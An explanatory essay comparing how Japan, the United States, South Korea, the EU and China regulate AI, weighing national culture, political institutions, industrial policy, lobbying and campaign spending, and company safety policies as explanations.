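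Japan, South Korea and Taiwan share China's Confucian heritage, but none of them requires chatbots to support an official ideology. Taiwan is the best comparison because most of its people have Chinese ancestry and speak Mandarin. Its AI Basic Act, which parliament passed in December 2025, sets out principles such as privacy, fairness and human autonomy, and has no penalties. Taiwan is a democracy and China is not, and that political difference can explain their different rules better than their shared heritage can.

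The companion rules may not be strong evidence of Confucian concern about family and personal relationships, because California has similar ones. Its law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires a plan for users who talk about suicide and reminders every three hours for children to take a break. Governments with very different traditions can evidently reach similar rules once many people start to confide in machines.

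Party rule fits the details of China's AI rules much better. China requires assessment and registration for services with "public opinion attributes" or the power to mobilise people, which is what a party worried about organised opposition would look for. The Cyberspace Administration already supervised online news and social media, so it is regulating AI much as it regulated the internet. Public opinion fits the rules badly, since Chinese survey respondents ranked job loss as their top AI worry.

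Dutta argues that AI policies succeed more often when they match a society's values. This is hard to test in China, because the government strongly influences which values people can express in public.

Industrial policy explains the limits of Chinese regulation. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI rules required companies to guarantee that training data was accurate and set fines of up to 100,000 yuan. The final version, three months later, required only steps to improve accuracy and left penalties to existing laws. It also exempted research and tools that companies don't offer to the public. A developer can therefore train a powerful model with few restrictions and face the political tests when it launches a chatbot in China. Du found that references to binding legislation in Chinese AI documents rose by 50% between 2017 and 2024, the largest increase among the places studied. China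 can use stricter language and still strongly support the industry, as long as the strictness applies mainly to content.

Concern about competition appears in all five places, but it mostly affects how much a rule costs companies or when it takes effect. Political and legal institutions better explain which risks each place addresses with binding rules.

| Place | Risks put first | Main instrument in early December 2026 | Explanation that fits best |
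|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Falling behind in AI; since 2026, cyberattacks and other dangers from powerful models | Guidelines and a law without penalties; the government has yet to submit a bill that adds them | Labour shortage and weak investment for the soft start; cyberattacks and companies' refusals for the change |
| United States | Losing the lead and cyberattacks (federal); disasters from advanced AI (California and New York) | Executive orders and export controls; California's law in force, New York's due in January 2027 | Presidential power and the lack of a federal AI law |
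| South Korea | Harm from high-impact uses; unlabelled AI content | AI Basic Act in force; no fines before 22 January 2027 | Regulatory habits for the binding form; industrial ambition for the light penalties |
| European Union | Discrimination and other violations of rights; since 2026, also dangers from powerful models | AI Act partly in force; high-risk rules due in 2027 and 2028 | Rights law and the single market; competition for the delays |
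| China | Political content and social disorder; also fakes and dependence on companions | Binding rules on public services; voluntary advice on frontier risks | Party rule; industrial policy for the exemptions |

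## Company interests, lobbying and competition between countries

Competition seems to have changed the cost and timing of AI rules more than the risks they cover, but the evidence for this is mostly what governments did. Companies' statements, spending and safety policies are more direct evidence of what businesses want and how often they get it.

### What businesses told the European Commission

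In 2020, a year before it proposed the AI Act, the European Commission asked for comments on its plans and received 1,216 responses. Political scientists later analysed 505 of them, leaving out private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents. About 40% came from companies and business associations. The others included NGOs, universities, trade unions and public authorities.

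Respondents rated six concerns about AI, such as safety, discrimination and violations of fundamental rights. They also rated six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. The scale ran from 1 (not important at all) to 5 (very important). The table gives the researchers' estimated averages.

| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
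|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Universities and research institutes | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were the least worried group and the least keen on strict rules, as the market explanation predicts. But they rated mandatory requirements above 4, so few of them wanted no regulation at all. Technology companies wanted about as much regulation as other businesses.

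Businesses also supported strict requirements less in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, as measured by an index covering start-ups, investment and listed companies. Their predicted support fell from about 4.4 at the bottom of the index to about 4.1 at the top. The gap between businesses and other organisations was also wider in countries with stronger AI sectors.

Businesses and NGOs still disagreed after the researchers allowed for differences between countries, so national culture can't explain the gap. This is some of the best evidence that market forces matter. But these are public statements from before ChatGPT, and a company can support human oversight publicly and then lobby against the clause that requires it. The averages also combine all six concerns, so they don't show whether businesses and NGOs would put different risks first.

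### The dispute over general-purpose models

Some European governments changed their position on AI rules once they had companies to protect. In December 2022, the EU's member states agreed on a negotiating position that included duties for general-purpose AI. Three French researchers founded Mistral the following April, and it soon became France's main hope of competing with OpenAI. Germany had Aleph Alpha, which announced about $500 million in funding in November 2023. That month, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models themselves.

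In a joint paper, the three governments argued that the law should regulate uses of AI, not the underlying technology. They pointed out that the same model can serve a harmless or a dangerous purpose, and that Europe's developers were much smaller than their American rivals. Supporters of binding rules replied that a flaw in one model spreads to every product built on it. They added that if developers had no duties, the small European companies using their models would have to deal with problems they couldn't fix.

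Negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023.

| Issue | European Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models with legal duties | All foundation models | None | All general-purpose models, with lighter duties for many open-source ones |
| Safety | Identify and reduce risks before release | Codes of conduct and published descriptions of each model | Tests, risk reduction and incident reports, but only for models with "systemic risk" |
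| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Fines |

The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. None of the models Mistral had released by then came near that threshold, so the strictest duties applied at first to American developers. The three governments failed to prevent the regulation of models, but their own companies escaped most of the burden.

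Mistral also had good political connections. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, had become an adviser and shareholder, and he campaigned against the rules. In February 2024, weeks after the member states approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament then asked whether they had made concessions to a European champion that was about to work with Microsoft.

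Lobbying may not explain the whole change. ChatGPT's success between December 2022 and November 2023 could have persuaded governments of AI's economic value without lobbying from Mistral. Italy also resisted, although it had no comparable company. But national values can hardly have changed in those 11 months, and Germans strongly prefer safety to innovation when researchers make them choose.

The outcome also shows the limits of business influence. The EU's three largest economies could not remove the duties because the Parliament also had to agree to the law. A country where one leader could decide alone might have adopted only a code of conduct.

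### Campaign money in the United States

American AI companies and their investors funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation in the 2026 midterm elections through super PACs, campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single federal framework that overrides stricter state laws, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

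AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Citation Needed puts Leading the Future's share at $37.6 million. If both figures are right, supporters of stronger safeguards spent at least as much on these races as supporters of light regulation.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent opponent without changing the policy the district's voters were likely to get.

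Before the general election, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by the Leading the Future network had won their primaries, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. This record can mislead, because a donor who backs favourites will have a high success rate even if the money changes nothing. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains the problem using the cryptocurrency super PACs that Leading the Future copied. The main crypto network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

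The AI networks became more cautious as the year went on. Shortly before the vote, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that they had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race in November was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

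Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that voters' anger about data centres helped Democrats win. Voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Industry money may have backfired. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that it was making AI a more visible issue. However, the results are weak evidence of which safety risks Americans would put first, because electricity bills and noise from data centres are very different concerns from loss of control over AI.

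Spending can influence politicians even when it does not win elections. A member of Congress who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and that decision would not appear in the voting record. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that earlier gifts to Trump's side brought clear "returns" in policy. The timing of the 2025 deregulation fits this claim, but Trump had promised during the campaign to revoke Biden's AI order, so he might have done so without the gifts. The gifts also did not prevent the controls of June 2026.

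Congress has still not passed a law overriding state AI laws, which is Leading the Future's main goal. NOTUS attributes the failure of two attempts in 2025 to opposition from both parties. Companies may have had more success influencing the details of state laws. New York's governor reduced the RAISE Act's maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million after months of industry lobbying.

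### Lobbyists in Washington and Brussels

Lobbying by AI companies in Washington is growing fast. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between July and September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

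A lobbying total for "the AI industry" adds together spending by companies that want different laws. Anthropic supports some binding rules, and it spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The head of one campaign group therefore exaggerated when telling POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

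The available totals for lobbying in Brussels cover the whole digital industry. Its annual spending rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Meta spent the most, at €10 million, followed by Microsoft and Apple with €7 million each, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025). American companies also met EU decision-makers more often than any single European company did. Between the European election of 2024 and October 2026, Google had 302 such meetings, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, according to Andersen's *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (2026).

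| Spending | Amount | Aim | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, races for Congress | $37.6 million | Light federal rules that override state laws | No such law; its largest bet on a competitive general election race lost |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, Washington, third quarter of 2026 | $7.5 million | Varies by company | No federal AI safety law |
| Digital industry, Brussels, 2025 | €151 million | Mostly lighter digital rules | AI Act's high-risk rules delayed, main duties kept |

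Lobbying spending alone isn't enough to judge companies' influence, because they spend more when a government threatens to regulate them. Europe attracts a lot of lobbying partly because its rules are strict, so a simple comparison between countries might wrongly suggest that lobbying produces strict laws.

Campaigners look for signs of lobbying influence by comparing lobbyists' demands with official texts. An NGO analysis on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre argues that the Digital Omnibus repeats messages that technology companies had promoted for years, such as the claim that data protection holds back AI. The similarity suggests that lobbying had an effect, but European leaders were also worried about economic growth and could have reached the same conclusion from the EU's own reports on competitiveness. Changes that only one company or industry wanted would be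 better evidence of lobbying influence.

Governments can also promote companies' interests. Duffy (2026), in *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa*, reports that Germany and Ireland supported the industry's campaign to weaken European data protection. Market forces easily explain Ireland's position, since Google, Meta and Apple have their European headquarters there and pay large amounts of tax. Germany's memories of secret policing would be expected to make it favour data protection, so its support for the campaign is harder to explain by culture.

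### Did European rules spread or weaken?

According to the theory of the Brussels effect, companies will apply EU rules everywhere. For AI, this seems to depend on whether a rule covers the model or the product. Training a leading model costs so much that no developer is likely to build a separate one for Europe, so a safety test that the EU requires will usually benefit users elsewhere too. Holding back a product is much cheaper. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, nearly four months after launching it in the United States and Britain, and in 2024 Meta refused to release its new image-processing models there.

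On this reasoning, the EU should have more influence abroad over dangers that arise from a model's abilities, such as help with weapons, than over those from a particular use, such as biased hiring. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models is some evidence for this. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models should assess and reduce severe risks. But several of these companies had published similar policies before the code existed, and European officials and the companies borrowed from each other.

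Other governments, including South Korea's and Vietnam's, have copied parts of the AI Act. Vietnam's law, passed in December 2025, sorts AI by risk, and Brazil's Senate had approved a similar bill a year earlier. Canada, by contrast, let its AI bill lapse in January 2025. The European model has spread much less widely than European privacy law did.

The EU has also dropped some of its own plans. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. The announcement came within a day of US Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris warning against excessive regulation. But the Commission must have prepared its decision earlier, and it said that member states and the Parliament were unlikely to agree. Kroet notes that pressure from Washington on the EU's AI and platform rules was increasing that year. Such pressure is a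 form of competition between countries that works through trade threats and diplomacy rather than through companies moving their investment.

Light rules don't guarantee investment. Private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and $4.5 billion in Britain, according to Stanford's AI Index. Britain attracted only about 4% of the American total despite having no general AI law. The size of the home market, the supply of venture capital and the presence of companies such as Google probably matter more than light rules. Governments may still loosen rules because they believe it will attract investors, as Japan did in 2025.

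### Privacy law, culture and AI patents

The best-known evidence that strict rules reduce innovation comes from privacy law, which is older than AI law. In *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025) studied the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. They counted 559,962 American patents for AI inventions from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019.

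Yoon and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change. Suppose that after the law's announcement, patents rose by 80% in EU countries and by 100% elsewhere. If the two groups had been moving in parallel before, the researchers would attribute the 10% shortfall (1.8 ÷ 2 = 0.9) to the law. They report a shortfall of 10.8%.

The shortfall varied with Hofstede's culture scores. It was about 8 percentage points smaller for every ten extra points of individualism, and about 3 percentage points larger for every ten extra points of uncertainty avoidance. The proposed explanation is that inventors in individualist societies look for ways around an obstacle, while inventors who dislike uncertainty worry about breaking the law and hold back.

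If this is right, culture affects how much a rule costs, and governments in countries with high uncertainty avoidance would have a commercial reason to resist strict AI rules. The usual prediction is that such countries want clear rules early. Japan, which scores high, would fit the commercial explanation well. But Greece, Portugal and Belgium score even higher, and it was France and Germany, which had companies to protect, that led the resistance to Europe's rules for general-purpose models.

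One weakness of the study is that it dates the GDPR from 2011, when the EU's data protection supervisor called for a new approach to privacy. The Commission did not propose the law until 2012, and enforcement began in 2018. Another weakness is that other events could help explain the result. American and Chinese companies led the deep learning boom that began around 2012, while Europe was dealing with a debt crisis. Yoon and colleagues got a similar result when they used 2016 or 2018 as the starting date, but that could also happen if Europe was steadily falling behind for other reasons.

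The comparison group is also a problem, because the GDPR applies to American companies that handle Europeans' data. The researchers tested the cultural traits one at a time, although some overlap heavily. Individualist countries tend to be less accepting of hierarchy (a correlation of −0.69), so the results for those two traits may be largely the same result.

Yoon and colleagues left Japan and South Korea out of their main analysis because both already had privacy laws about as strict as the GDPR. This weakens the claim that Japanese culture prefers soft law. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and Japan added binding safeguards for Europeans' data to gain that status in 2019. Countries that copy the AI Act get no comparable benefit, which may help explain why Japan accepted European standards for privacy but not for AI.

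### Do companies from one country behave alike?

If national culture decided how companies treat AI risks, developers from the same country should have similar safety policies. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asked independent experts to grade eight developers. The table also includes Mistral, which the experts did not grade.

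| Developer | Country | Safety grade | EU code of practice | Published the weights of its leading models in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | Signed | No |
| OpenAI | United States | C+ | Signed | No |
| Google DeepMind | United States and Britain | C | Signed | No |
| xAI | United States | D | Signed safety chapter only | Older models only |
| Meta | United States | D | Refused | Yes |
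| Z.ai | China | D | Did not sign | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | D | Did not sign | Yes |
| Alibaba | China | D− | Did not sign | Mostly |
| Mistral | France | Not graded | Signed | Some |

American developers differ widely. Meta and xAI received the same grade as two of the three Chinese companies, and they are much closer to DeepSeek than to Anthropic. A shared American faith in enterprise can't explain why Google signed the European code and Meta refused.

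The Chinese companies are more alike, but the index may exaggerate how careless they are because it rewards voluntary policies and public disclosure. The institute acknowledged in an earlier edition that self-governance is less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that Chinese companies rely on it less because the state already regulates them. Both culture and institutions could therefore lower their grades without making their models more dangerous. The grades are also a year old.

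Business models explain part of the pattern. Several of the low-scoring companies publish their models' weights, which helps a trailing developer win users quickly. Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't monitor how people use it or switch it off, so it can't apply many of the safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI describe. Companies in the United States, China and France have all published weights.

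Mistral comes from Europe, which has the strictest AI law. When the French non-profit SaferAI rated six developers' risk management in October 2024, Mistral came near the bottom, with Meta and xAI. It later signed the EU code. Europe's supposed caution did not make Mistral cautious, but European law may have led it to promise more.

Companies also have internal cultures. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of disagreements about safety, and in 2023 the company promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if competitors did not. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company would still publish reports on the risks of its models.

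Anthropic gave competition as its reason, which is unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's defenders argue that if one careful developer paused, less careful ones would take the lead. Critics reply that a safety promise means little if a company can withdraw it when keeping it would hurt the business. This pressure gives a company with strong safety values a reason to want binding rules, because rules that cover everybody would not put it at a disadvantage to its rivals.

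### When customers pay for safety

Companies can also make money by being safer than their rivals, if enough customers care about safety. A bank that buys an AI system wants one that won't leak its customers' records, and a school wants one that won't talk to children about suicide. A reputation for safety also helps developers recruit researchers, and they can lose users after a scandal.

The best evidence so far concerns values more than safety. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, its Claude app reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Many people evidently chose Claude because they approved of the company's position. But the app was free to download, and the government's retaliation put valuable contracts at risk.

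Anthropic has also done well with business customers. Menlo Ventures, one of its investors, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models in 2025, compared with 27% for OpenAI. Its models were very good at writing code, which is a simpler explanation for this success than its emphasis on safety, although the safety explanation would suit the company better.

Even customers who want safer AI will pay for only some kinds of safety. A bank has a reason to pay for better protection against leaks because it bears the cost of them. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that strangers can't use to design a pathogen, because almost all of that harm would fall on other people, which economists call an externality. Market forces should therefore push companies to deal with leaks, errors and embarrassing output before catastrophic misuse or loss of control,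 unless a government forces them to change that order. Japanese managers' worry about leaks fits this pattern, as does governments' decision in 2026 to concentrate on the most powerful models.

Culture may still influence what customers ask for. If German buyers insist on privacy more than American buyers do, companies will offer more of it in Germany, and culture will be part of the cause of that market outcome. Researchers could test this by offering banks and hospitals in Japan, Germany and the United States the same choice of AI systems, which would differ in price, speed and safety record. If culture matters most, Japanese banks' choices should resemble those of Japanese hospitals more than those of American banks.
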